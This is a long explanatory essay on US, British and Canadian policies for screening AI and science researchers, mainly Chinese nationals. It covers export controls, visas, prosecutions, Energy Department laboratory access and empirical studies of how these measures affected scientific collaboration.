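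Material requirements limit the spread of AI less than they limited the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that knew how to build a bomb still needed uranium, reactors and enormous factories. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can try to control, but once the model exists, a thief can copy its weights and run them on far less hardware. Guarding the weights therefore matters more than guarding most nuclear research papers did, and withholding publications, as the physicists did, helps less. The Manhattan Project also had a single customer, in wartime, whereas AI companies sell the use of their models all over the world, which makes it hard to keep the technology secret from foreigners.

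AI also has no equivalent of restricted data, because no general law makes a dangerous method secret from the moment it is created. Congress could write one, but it would have to define the forbidden subject. Defining it was easier for atomic weapons than it would be for methods that also improve translation software or medical scans.

Cryptography is a closer precedent for AI than nuclear physics, because it was software, it was useful to civilians, and foreigners could develop it too. American controls did little good once comparable programs were available abroad. The Corson panel's fourth condition had already taken foreign availability into account, and many AI methods would fail it, because an American restriction protects very little when Chinese researchers publish the same idea. A method known only to one American company might meet all four conditions, so a panel applying Corson's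 test today would have to judge case by case.

Bernstein's argument applies less easily to model weights than to source code. The judges treated code as speech because a programmer can read it and learn how the program works. Nobody can read billions of learned numbers that way, although a lawyer could still argue that releasing them communicates something to other researchers. A larger difference is that Bernstein, Hellman and the universities opposed the government because they had work they wanted to publish, whereas a company that keeps its best methods secret for commercial reasons has no such complaint. The 1985 directive also doesn't help Lin, who only wants to keep working at such a company.

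## Governments name AI a strategic technology and screen researchers, 2017–2026

Nearly all the American rules on clearances, exports and fundamental research were in place by 2016, and none singled out AI. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In the plan, the State Council set targets for the size of the industry and called for closer links between civilian and military research.

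China's AI plan listed openness and open-source work among its principles, and it did not stop any Chinese researcher from publishing or travelling. China's limits on travel came later. The plan offered researchers money and jobs, and told officials to recruit leading AI scientists from abroad, partly through existing schemes such as the Thousand Talents Programme. Such a scheme might offer a scientist a salary, a laboratory and a title at a Chinese university, sometimes for only a few months' work a year. A professor in Ohio who accepted such an offer in 2017 broke no general American law, but within five years could lose a federal grant because of the same contract.

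### The American lists, 2018–2020

In August 2018, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which directed the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. Before adding a technology, officials had to consider whether other countries were developing it, whether a control would harm American research, and whether the control would slow the technology's spread. The Corson panel had raised much the same questions in 1982.

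In November 2018 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a notice listing fourteen categories of technology that it might control. One was AI, with eleven examples including neural networks, computer vision and expert systems, which were already decades old. The Bureau was only requesting comments. If it had controlled everything in the notice, an American laboratory might have needed a licence to show a Chinese colleague almost any unpublished AI code.

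The Bureau never did so. In January 2020 it controlled one narrow kind of AI software, used to train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data, and required a licence for every country except Canada. The law could have restricted most of the work of Lin, the Chinese engineer on a work visa, but the control covered only one speciality.

The Bureau also used the Entity List, adding 28 Chinese organisations in October 2019, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. It cited their part in the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, not stolen research. Megvii employed a researcher who had co-written the residual-learning paper. He could still publish. The licence requirement applied to his employer, so it no longer affected researchers who left Megvii for an unlisted company.

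### Prosecutions, visas and disclosure forms

In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Many of its cases against academics instead accused them of hiding a Chinese post, grant or talent contract from an American agency that funded their research. Prosecutors argued that the agency had paid out money because of a false statement, so a mistake or a lie on a grant form could become a federal crime.

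These prosecutions had mixed results. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard, of lying about his ties to the Thousand Talents Programme. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a jury could not reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, after learning that the Energy Department would have given him his grant even if he had disclosed his Chinese connections. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the China Initiative and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

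The US Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022, though prosecutors could still bring the same charges. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had found no racial bias in the prosecutions but that the programme had created a damaging impression of bias.

In May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on visas for graduate students or visiting researchers if they have or once had ties to an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy". Under that strategy, China applies civilian technology to military ends. Undergraduates, green-card holders and people in fields that the government considers harmless are exempt.

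The government never published a list of the organisations, so applicants can't easily plan around the rule. A student with a first degree from the Harbin Institute of Technology, which has close links to the arms industry, might apply to study machine learning in Michigan and be refused because of the degree alone, even if they had never done military work. President Biden left the proclamation in force.

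In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a much broader threat, saying the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", which he didn't define. The threat lasted about two weeks, until Trump announced a trade deal with China in June and said that Chinese students were welcome.

Unlike the visa rules, the disclosure rules also cover Americans. In January 2021, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which directed agencies to require fuller disclosure from anyone seeking federal research money. Under the Biden administration's guidance, written a year later, researchers must list their paid and unpaid posts, other support, including free laboratory space, and any contract with a foreign talent programme. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also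 run a security programme that covers foreign travel, computer security and training.

In 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act went beyond disclosure and required agencies to exclude people in "malign" foreign talent programmes from the projects they fund. The Energy Department had already barred its own employees and laboratory contractors from such programmes in 2019, its head of intelligence told Congress in *Testimony of Jay Tilden* (Tilden, 2025). The department's grant applicants must now take research security training in the year before they apply. In riskier fields they may also have to declare foreign connections going back ten years, another department official explained in *Testimony of Mr. Jeremy Ison* (Ison, 2026).

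Ellen, an American citizen, has to fill in the same forms as Lin. If she once held a summer post in Shanghai, she must disclose it, and someone at the agency will decide what it means.

### A memorandum for talent and a rule for weights

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI intended to both protect laboratories and recruit foreigners. It directed intelligence agencies to pay more attention to foreign spying on American AI developers and to help them guard against it. The memorandum also treated the entry of highly skilled AI workers as a national security priority, and called on the departments concerned to use their existing powers to bring them in quickly and to look for ways to speed up the extra security checks that delay visas for people in sensitive fields.

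The two aims are compatible, since checks can be both quick and careful if enough people do them. But the memorandum couldn't create a new type of visa or raise the limits on existing ones, which Congress sets. Many of its instructions were to study a problem and report back, and Biden left office three months after issuing it.

In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department issued the first American export rule written specifically for model weights. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which only the largest training runs reached. Exporting them would have required a licence, with a broad exception for companies based in the United States and eighteen close allies. Published weights were exempt, and so were unpublished weights of models weaker than the best published model, because anyone could already obtain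 a better one.

On 13 May, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Officials called the rule burdensome and said it would damage relations with countries outside the favoured group.

The US government has been more persistent about chips. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using these chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The rule could matter more to an engineer at a Chinese AI company than any restriction on papers or visas, because it limits the experiments the company can run.

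### Britain checks the person, Canada checks the grant

Britain and Canada both screen AI researchers. The British government checks a foreigner's identity and background before letting that person begin, while the Canadian government mostly checks which institutions the people on a project are currently connected to.

Britain's Foreign Office has run the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) since 2007. At first it screened foreign postgraduate students whose subjects might help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles to carry them. The government extended it to advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and to foreign researchers in 2021. The subjects it covers include computer science and AI.

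A university first offers the applicant a place, checks whether the subject is on the list and supplies a short description of the proposed research. The applicant then fills in a free online form about past study, jobs, publications, funding and referees. Officials compare the applicant's history with the research and issue or refuse a certificate, usually within several weeks. Without the certificate the applicant can't get the visa, and a substantial change in the research can mean applying again. A refused applicant can ask for a review but has no right of appeal, and learns little about the reasons.

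Citizens of the European Union, the United States and a few other countries, including Japan and South Korea, don't need a certificate, so Ellen could start a doctorate in machine learning at Edinburgh without one. Lin and Ravi would both have to apply, because Britain's requirement depends on citizenship. Ravi has an American green card but is still an Indian citizen.

Since May 2024, Canada has applied its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, which relies on two public lists. The first contains eleven areas of technology, one of which is AI and big data. The second contains universities and institutes with links to foreign military or security services. When the government published it in January 2024, it had about a hundred entries, most of them Chinese and the rest Iranian or Russian.

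The federal research councils won't fund a project if it aims to advance a listed technology and anyone working on it under the grant is currently affiliated with or supported by a listed institution. The main applicants sign a statement that they comply with this rule, and the councils can check. The rule doesn't cover a biologist who only uses an existing AI tool, because the research must aim to advance the technology itself.

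The policy applies regardless of nationality. Lin, with a Harbin degree but no remaining connection to the university, can work on a Canadian AI grant. Ellen can't while she holds a visiting chair there, but she could resign from it and then apply. Proclamation 10043 has almost the opposite effect, since Lin's old degree might be disqualifying, while Ellen's chair wouldn't affect her right to enter the United States.

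Canada's method is fairer to applicants, who can check whether they qualify before they apply. It is also easier to evade, since it relies on people to declare their own ties and doesn't cover company-funded research. A British official can at least notice inconsistencies in a curriculum vitae, but nobody outside the Foreign Office can tell how often that happens or how many harmless applicants are refused.

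The United States has a rule similar to Canada's for some military research funding. The defence act for fiscal 2026 continues to restrict Defense Department research funding where an individual has support from a listed foreign institution, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary by an association of research universities. A much broader bill from Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would have denied federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with risky institutions controlled by a foreign adversary. It passed the House but was left out of the defence act, as Klepper and Tang reported for the Associated Press.

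### The Genesis Mission and the laboratories

On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the order directed the Energy Department to build an AI and supercomputing platform for research in fields such as biotechnology and advanced materials. The department was to draw on its seventeen national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work mainly on nuclear weapons. Many of the others do mostly open science and host visitors from all over the world.

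Within weeks the order had intensified an old dispute about those visitors. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China and the House intelligence committee published *Containment Breach*, a report on the department's research security. They found about 4,350 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged the department's support and involved Chinese institutions. About half of these involved what they called China's defence research and industrial base. The committees also cited the "Los Alamos Club", more than 160 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and later returned to China, where some joined military programmes.

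The count of papers needs care because the committees defined the defence base broadly enough to include universities that a defence agency helps to run, even when a paper comes from a civilian department. They also acknowledged that many authors thank a laboratory by citing the contract that funds the whole laboratory, which obscures how much support a given project received. China could also have read the published papers without any collaboration. The Los Alamos group is better evidence for the committees' case, because working in a laboratory teaches skills that a paper doesn't convey, as J. Fred Bucy's panel had argued about Soviet visitors in 1976.

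Some of the partners are still hard to defend, including the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. The Chinese embassy replied that American politicians were "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Klepper and Tang.

On 13 January 2026 eleven Republican senators, led by Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from all national laboratory sites, information and technology. The ban requested in their letter, which Cotton's office released as *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), is not limited to AI.

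### Why one source says 3,200 and another 2,000

The senators wrote that the department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. *Containment Breach* reported nearly 2,000 at the laboratories in 2025. The two figures count different things, so they do not show a fall of more than a third. Another letter, from the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026), gives the department's own figures for fiscal 2025, which help distinguish the two counts.

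| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 3,200 | fiscal 2024 | Chinese nationals approved for access to sites, information or technology, without green-card holders | Office of Senator Tom Cotton |
| nearly 2,000 | 2025 | Chinese nationals employed or hosted | House Select Committee on China |
| about 1,900 | fiscal 2025 | short visits | Office of Senator Mike Lee |
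| about 1,300 | fiscal 2025 | long research assignments | Office of Senator Mike Lee |
| about 2,100 | fiscal 2025 | employment | Office of Senator Mike Lee |
| over 5,000 | fiscal 2025 | uses of shared research facilities, in person or remotely | Office of Senator Mike Lee |

The 3,200 figure is a count of approvals over a year, which can include people who visited for two days or who received information without visiting. The 2,000 figure is closer to a headcount of people working there. Someone who arrived in 2023 on a two-year approval might still have been in the laboratory in 2025 without needing a new approval in fiscal 2024. Neither group contains the other, so adding or subtracting the figures makes no sense.

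The House report isn't entirely consistent either. It describes its 2,000 people in one place as researchers and contractors whom the laboratories employ or host, and in another as contractors employed in person. Either way, the figure is close to the 2,100 employees in the department's data. The visits and long assignments for fiscal 2025 add up to 3,200, the same as the senators' earlier figure, which may therefore have left out employees. But that figure was for a different year, so the match could be a coincidence.

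About 2,000 is the better estimate of how many Chinese citizens work at the laboratories. The true number is higher if the count omits green-card holders, as the senators' figure does.

Some press reports confused permission for unclassified access with security clearance. ANI, an Indian news agency, wrote that the 3,200 Chinese nationals given this permission had "received clearance" to work at the laboratories.

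### How the laboratories screen a visitor

The US Department of Energy rewrote its rules for giving foreign nationals access to its laboratories in March 2026, in an internal order titled *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*. Suppose a Chinese researcher wants to spend a year working on machine learning at Oak Ridge, a laboratory in Tennessee with no weapons-design role. The laboratory must state what the researcher will see and where they will work, why the visit is necessary, and which of the department's programmes it serves. The researcher fills in an extra questionnaire for people connected with "countries of risk", which include China. Counterintelligence staff then arrange a check of government records, for which the order recommends allowing 45 days.

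If the department's risk matrix marks the area of work as restricted, the local federal manager must first agree to pursue the request. The laboratory has to explain how the visit would benefit the United States, and an under secretary, or someone they name, makes the final decision. An approval for a Chinese citizen lasts at most two years, compared with four for most other foreigners on less sensitive work. Even after approval, Lin can't host another Chinese visitor.

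Much of this doesn't apply to Lin's published work. The order exempts access to information that is already public or that the laboratory has documented plans to publish, as long as the subject isn't sensitive. Researchers from countries of risk can also use many of the department's shared research facilities without the risk-matrix review, but the other checks still apply.

Export law treats Ravi like an American, but this order doesn't. It has separate provisions for permanent residents, and Berkeley Lab's guidance on an earlier version says they count as foreign nationals. Ravi would need approval to work at Oak Ridge, and Lin's Chinese citizenship would still matter there even with a green card.

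A December 2024 law bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three weapons laboratories unless they receive an individual waiver, which requires a written certification to Congress that the visit serves national security. According to Ison, when the department applied the law, it revoked access for everyone covered at the laboratories except three people, who received waivers. He didn't say how many people lost access.

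### The arguments for and against a ban

The senators wanted to extend something like the weapons-laboratory rule to the other fourteen laboratories. They argued that vetting cannot work because the counterintelligence office has too many applicants to examine and China hides people's links to the Communist Party. Even an honest scientist with no such links, they said, could come under pressure from Beijing after taking the job. In their June 2026 letter, they also wrote that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every citizen to cooperate with the intelligence services.

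The department could meet the first objection by hiring more investigators or accepting fewer visitors. The last is much harder to answer, because no check of a person's past can show what a government will demand in the future. Someone who fully accepts this argument has little reason to limit restrictions to the national laboratories, since it applies just as well to Chinese citizens at universities and AI companies. It also applies to naturalised Americans, whose parents Beijing can threaten too.

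Paul Dabbar, the department's under secretary for science in Trump's first term, proposed a slightly softer version in testimony to a Senate committee, the South China Morning Post reported. He suggested a default ban, with waivers from the department. Cotton's bill, the GATE Act, introduced in March 2025, would have covered citizens of five countries. By June 2026 its sponsors were complaining in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026) that Democrats were blocking it in committee.

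Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, preferred security checks to exclusion. *Heinrich Examines Counterintelligence Risks at National Labs*, from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, records his reminder that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe came from countries the United States was fighting. The comparison is awkward for the senators, who had called Genesis a modern Manhattan Project. It isn't conclusive, because Fermi and Bethe were refugees who had settled in America for good, whereas some of today's visitors intend to go home, as the Los Alamos group did.

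### What the Energy Department answered

The department does not appear to have published a reply to the January letter, but its position is clear enough from two appearances before Congress. The day after the House report came out, Tilden told a House subcommittee that attracting the world's most skilled scientists was "crucial to win the race on AI". He wanted checks based on the risk of the work and the person's behaviour, and warned against blanket prohibitions.

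Ison, chief of staff to the under secretary for science, testified seven months later. He too argued that a blanket ban could harm American science and wanted the strictest controls where the risk was highest. But he put much more weight on replacing foreign researchers in the long run, and said the research enterprise should be powered "first and foremost, by American talent". He also said the department was reviewing its whole approach to research security in response to *Containment Breach*.

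The department had tightened its checks without accepting the ban. Most of these changes implemented the 2024 law, so the senators' letter probably had little to do with them. The senators evidently weren't satisfied, since Cotton and Lee wrote again in June 2026 to ask whether the department would reduce or cap the number of Chinese nationals.

Congress may decide the question instead. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defence bill for fiscal 2026 contained new limits on nationals of the same four countries at Energy Department facilities. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, a House intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would withhold intelligence money from national laboratories unless they restrict access by people from designated countries.

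### Work visas are a separate dispute

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration also made it harder for companies to sponsor foreign workers, but the reasons it gave were wages and layoffs, not national security. On 18 September Trump signed Executive Order 14431, which tells officials to consider whether an employer seeking H-1B workers has laid off similar American workers in the past year or plans to. According to the National Law Review, the order accuses some employers of using the visas to undercut American pay. Companies that have made layoffs may still apply, but officials will count the layoffs against them.

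On 8 October the Labor Department said it would stop processing labour certifications for eight large employers. A labour certification is the first step towards most employment-based green cards, and shows that no qualified American is available for the job. The department published no notice and cited no legal authority. Trump had also renewed a $100,000 charge on the entry of new H-1B workers, but a court had blocked it and the government's appeal was pending.

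These measures all apply regardless of whether the worker is Chinese or knows how to train a frontier model. A French accountant and a Chinese AI engineer at the same company face the same obstacle, and neither can remove it by passing a background check.

The two systems can still combine to restrict one person. H-1B status generally lasts six years, and a worker can usually stay longer only if the employer starts the green-card process in time. If Lin's employer is one of the eight and hasn't filed, Lin may have to leave when the six years run out. Until then, the export rules limit what code the laboratory can show Lin. A measure meant to protect American wages would then prolong a security restriction on Lin, although no official has decided that Lin is a risk.

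## What screening did to scientific exchange

Few scientists were prosecuted under the China Initiative. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, began its own inquiries into undisclosed foreign support in 2018. Jia, Roberts and colleagues reported in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024) that the publicly known cases involved 214 scientists by July 2021. But tens of thousands of American scientists had worked with someone in China, and many changed their plans without hearing from an investigator. Most studies that try to measure this effect cover biomedicine or science as a whole, and little of the evidence is about AI.

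### Fear and departures

The best-known survey is by Xie, Lin and colleagues, in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). They asked academics of Chinese descent in the United States about their work and safety, and 1,304 replied between December 2021 and March 2022, according to Xinhua (2023), China's state news agency. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 42 per cent were afraid of conducting research. Stanford SCCEI, a university centre that studies China's economy, adds that 61 per cent had considered leaving the country and 45 per cent were avoiding applying for federal grants. Recruiting the best international students was harder than five years earlier for 86 per cent, according to *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023).

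The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many other scientists felt the same way. People who felt threatened may also have been more likely to answer. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023) discloses that Xie and Lin chair a committee of the forum, which is an advocacy group. Their role doesn't make the replies false, and a separate survey from 2021 points the same way. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) cites that survey, in which 50.7 per cent of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of surveillance by the US government, against 11.7 per cent of the others.

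Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on more than 200 million papers to trace where scientists worked. Departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. However, departures had been rising steadily for years, and the jobs on offer in China kept improving, so a before-and-after count can't show how many scientists left because of US policy rather than for a better job.

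### Separating policy from the pandemic and China's growth

The pandemic makes this harder still, because it closed laboratories and borders less than two years after the China Initiative began. To isolate the effect of policy, economists use a method called difference-in-differences. They take a group that the policy should have affected and a similar group that it shouldn't have, measure how much each one changed, and subtract:

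effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

A is the average for the affected group, and B is the average for the comparison group. The number 1 marks the years before the policy, and 2 marks the years after. Anything that changed both averages by the same amount cancels out.

For example, Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had written papers with someone in China with others whose foreign co-authors were all elsewhere. In the first group, a year's papers had gathered 384 citations per scientist on average before 2019 and only 147 afterwards. That looks like a collapse, but newer papers have had less time to collect citations. In the comparison group the average fell from 114 to 48. Had the first group fallen in the same proportion, it would have ended at about 161 citations. The actual figure was about 9 per cent lower than that, and only this shortfall needs explaining. (To compare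 proportions like this, the researchers take logarithms before subtracting.)

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the trends were parallel before the policy began. Even if they were, another event that affected one group more would bias the result. For example, China's pandemic controls may well have disrupted an American scientist with a partner in Wuhan more than one with a partner in Toronto.

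To account for China's own growth, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, compared researchers in China who had American co-authors with those who had European co-authors. Better Chinese universities should have helped both groups. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, returned to scientists in the United States but looked beyond biomedicine.

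| Study | Group the tensions should affect | Comparison group | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with co-authors in China | 78,086 with foreign co-authors, none in China | 2015–2021 |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 with foreign co-authors, none in China | 2014–2023 |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on US co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | 2013–2021 |
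| Flynn and colleagues, on the US | 45,177 US researchers with Chinese names | 228,139 other US researchers | 2013–2019 |
| Flynn and colleagues, on China | 5,983 researchers in China who mostly cited US over UK work | 5,994 who mostly cited UK over US work | 2013–2019 |

### American scientists with partners in China

After adjusting for each scientist's earlier record and Asian descent, Jia and colleagues found that scientists with Chinese partners published about 2 per cent fewer biomedical papers than expected, and that their papers drew 10 per cent fewer citations. The loss was larger for scientists of Asian descent.

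The pandemic probably doesn't explain the losses. The gap between the groups began changing in 2019, before the virus, and the losses were largest in fields that depended heavily on NIH money and Chinese partners. The differences between the two groups are a more serious problem. Scientists with Chinese partners published about six biomedical papers a year and the others three, so the first group contained more of the field's stars. Jia and colleagues reweighted the comparison group to resemble the first, and the estimate barely changed.

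They also interviewed twelve scientists, who described losing NIH money, losing students and collaborators from China, and being reluctant to start anything new with a Chinese institution. The 2021 survey also shows this reluctance. Aghion and colleagues report that 16 per cent of the American scientists who had recently done research involving China had cut short or suspended a collaboration there, most commonly because they wanted to keep their distance because of the China Initiative.

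Li and colleagues found that after 2018, scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 per cent less federal grant money a year than the comparison group. Some of these scientists also changed subject. Gang Chen of MIT, whose prosecution collapsed in 2022, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. To measure such moves across thousands of people, Li and colleagues compared the journals cited in each scientist's new papers with those the scientist had cited before.

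Overall, scientists who changed subject lost less money. But this wasn't true of those of Asian descent or those early in their careers, and in the fields that scientists were leaving fastest, switching was associated with even larger losses. Scientists choose whether to switch, so these differences don't prove that switching had any effect. The grant figures are also ambiguous, because they record awards but not applications. If 45 per cent of the academics in Xie's survey were avoiding federal grants, part of the 17.5 per cent may be money that scientists never applied for.

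By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95 per cent of the others. Exits were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. This breakdown by field is the closest that Li and colleagues come to AI, but their measure is shaky for AI because they counted anyone who published nothing for three years as having left. A computer scientist who joined a company that keeps its work secret would be counted the same as one who gave up research.

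### Researchers in China

Aghion and colleagues found that researchers in China who had relied on American co-authors received about 6 per cent fewer citations and published about 9 per cent fewer papers in leading journals. Their total number of papers fell by only about 1 per cent. These researchers found new co-authors outside the United States as quickly as they lost American ones, but the new co-authors had weaker citation records.

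The effect depended on the American collaborator's role. In many fields, the last name on a paper is that of the head of the laboratory. Researchers who had relied on Americans in that position published 23 per cent fewer papers in leading journals, while those whose American colleagues had been listed in the middle saw almost no decline. Aghion and colleagues excluded computer science from this test because they thought its papers too often list names alphabetically, so the result is not evidence about AI.

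Aghion and colleagues' estimate of the effect on China as a whole depends heavily on how far one extrapolates. The measured losses come to about 1 per cent of the country's yearly papers in leading journals. If everyone else who lost American co-authors was affected in the same proportion, China published 60,000 such papers in 2021 when it would otherwise have published about 72,000. They call the national effect modest, which is fair for the measured losses but not for the extrapolated ones.

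They also contradict themselves about the United States. In their discussion they wrote that the policy had harmed American science too, but in their conclusion they wrote that American researchers with Chinese partners did not appear to have suffered. Jia's results support the first claim. *Does Chinese research hinge on US co-authors?*, their 2023 draft, reported that Chinese researchers moved towards more basic research, but they no longer find this. The fall in citations is much more robust to changes in the sample and the method, though it depends on the assumption that the pandemic disrupted work with Americans and work with Europeans about equally.

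Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant loss of output in China. The two teams nearly agree on the number of papers, since Aghion's 1 per cent is barely distinguishable from zero, but they disagree on quality. Flynn's data end in 2019, which excludes the pandemic but leaves little time for the effects of lost partnerships to appear. Flynn and colleagues also sorted researchers by whose papers they cited rather than by whom they worked with, and researchers who only read American papers could keep reading them. Aghion's comparison is therefore a more direct measure of the effect of losing a co-author.

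Flynn and colleagues found that after 2015, Chinese teams cited American papers less relative to British ones, with the sharpest drop for recent, highly cited work. They may also have read American papers less, though no export rule stopped them from reading any. American teams cited Chinese work as often as before, except that teams with ethnically Chinese members cited it less. Flynn and colleagues suspect that these researchers were trying not to draw attention to Chinese connections.

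### Students who went elsewhere

For AI, the most useful results in *Building a Wall Around Science* are probably those on students. Flynn and colleagues collected the public CVs of 129,223 people who had started doctorates in science and technology worldwide between 2008 and 2019. From 2016 onwards, students with Chinese names became 15 per cent less likely to choose an American university, relative to other students. Those who finished a degree in the United States became 4 per cent less likely to take their first job there. Applied to official enrolment figures, the first estimate implies that about 5,760 fewer Chinese students enrolled at American universities over four years.

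Enrolment in China did not rise, and the missing students went to other English-speaking countries. This is evidence against the explanation that China's growth improved its universities, which would attract mainly Chinese students. The drop was also larger among students from highly ranked universities, who had the most choice. The CVs are imperfect evidence, since people post them voluntarily and an algorithm guessed each person's ethnicity from their name.

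The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that screening caused the decline. The decline began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative and the first new visa limits on Chinese students, and visa refusal rates did not jump. The decline was concentrated at universities in Republican-leaning states, although visa rules are the same nationwide. Among researchers already in the United States, those with Chinese names published about 8 per cent fewer papers than the comparison group after 2015, and the fall was about as large for those with no professional ties to China.

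Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were reacting more to real or perceived hostility than to any particular rule. Jia and colleagues found no such early decline among the scientists they studied, but they grouped them by their co-authors rather than by their names. The two findings could both be right if there was a general chilling effect from 2016 and further harm from 2019 to those with Chinese collaborators. If so, repealing a rule would bring back only some of the people who left or never came. The Justice Department had closed the China Initiative by the time Xie's survey ended, but the survey can't show whether anyone felt safer as a result.

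Simon (2026) writes in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that Chinese students and the young researchers who stayed on did much of the daily work in American laboratories, and that replacing them would take large new investment. Simon, who wants the United States to stay open to Chinese talent, saw little sign of that investment.

### AI researchers and AI companies

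Joint research on AI began to decline at about the same time. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that AI collaboration between China and the United States peaked in 2019, The Wire China reported. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, gives the same peak for critical technologies in general and attributes the decline to policies that protect research. The timing alone can't establish that those policies were the cause, since the pandemic followed within months.

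Europe provides a better test, though only for science as a whole. By Aghion's count, which splits the credit for each paper among its authors, the American share of Chinese researchers' papers fell from 3.5 per cent in 2017 to 2.4 per cent in 2021, while the European share was 2.4 per cent in both years. The pandemic is unlikely to have cut off Americans but not Europeans, so the tensions probably caused much of the fall. Even so, ASPI found that the United States remained China's biggest research partner, which fits alphaXiv's count of joint AI papers.

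Meanwhile, China's output kept growing. It presented more papers than the United States at NeurIPS 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis by the tracking service AI World cited by The Wire China. The Carnegie Endowment's author count for the same conference also put China ahead of the United States but ranked Peking University first, so the order of the leading institutions depends on the method. The Association for Computing Machinery, based in New York, published about 40,000 articles in 2025, and 40 per cent of them had corresponding authors in China, double the 2020 level. These figures do not measure the effect of screening, because China was catching up before it began, and none of the four teams reports a separate result for AI.

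Most of the leading AI researchers from China who were already in the United States stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 out of 100 were still there after six years, although 61 per cent of respondents to another survey had considered leaving. The gap is partly because it is much easier to consider leaving than to go. Sheehan and Zhuang also studied an elite with good jobs, while the survey drew on all of academia.

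Screening and hostility are more likely to have kept away the people who would have joined American AI next. A computer science professor at a leading public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. One professor's experience is weak evidence, but it fits Flynn's finding about students from the best universities. However, the national figure of 15 per cent may overstate the loss to the departments that AI companies recruit from, because Stanford, Berkeley and MIT are all in states that lean Democratic, where Flynn and colleagues found no decline.

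The findings on grants hardly apply inside the companies. Lin, the Chinese engineer in San Francisco, has no federal grant to lose, and no NIH official reads Lin's disclosure forms. The findings on students matter more, because a San Francisco laboratory hiring in 2023 would not have met a student who chose Toronto in 2018. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Suzan Sim and A-Sung Hong found that the tensions made highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies put more effort into their work, perhaps because they felt less secure. This is the opposite of what happened in universities, so the 10 per cent loss among biologists may not apply to engineers at OpenAI.

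### Was there less theft?

None of these studies measures how much theft or leakage the screening prevented, and apparently no other published study does either. Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that the harms they found have to be weighed against national security, but they don't attempt to do so. The amount prevented is hard to estimate because thefts that didn't happen leave no record, and researchers outside government don't know how much was leaking before 2018.

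Case counts are a poor measure of how often researchers passed on secrets. AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn*, from the Asian American Journalists Association, reports that about 90 per cent of the foreign interference cases that the NIH raised with institutions between 2017 and October 2024 involved China. The National Science Foundation, which funds research outside medicine, suspended 24 grants and ended 16 others over foreign ties between 2019 and October 2023. A researcher who hid a Chinese salary broke a rule and may deserve to lose a grant, but may never have passed on a secret. Aghion and colleagues point out that even under the China Initiative, only a small share of the cases included a charge of economic espionage.

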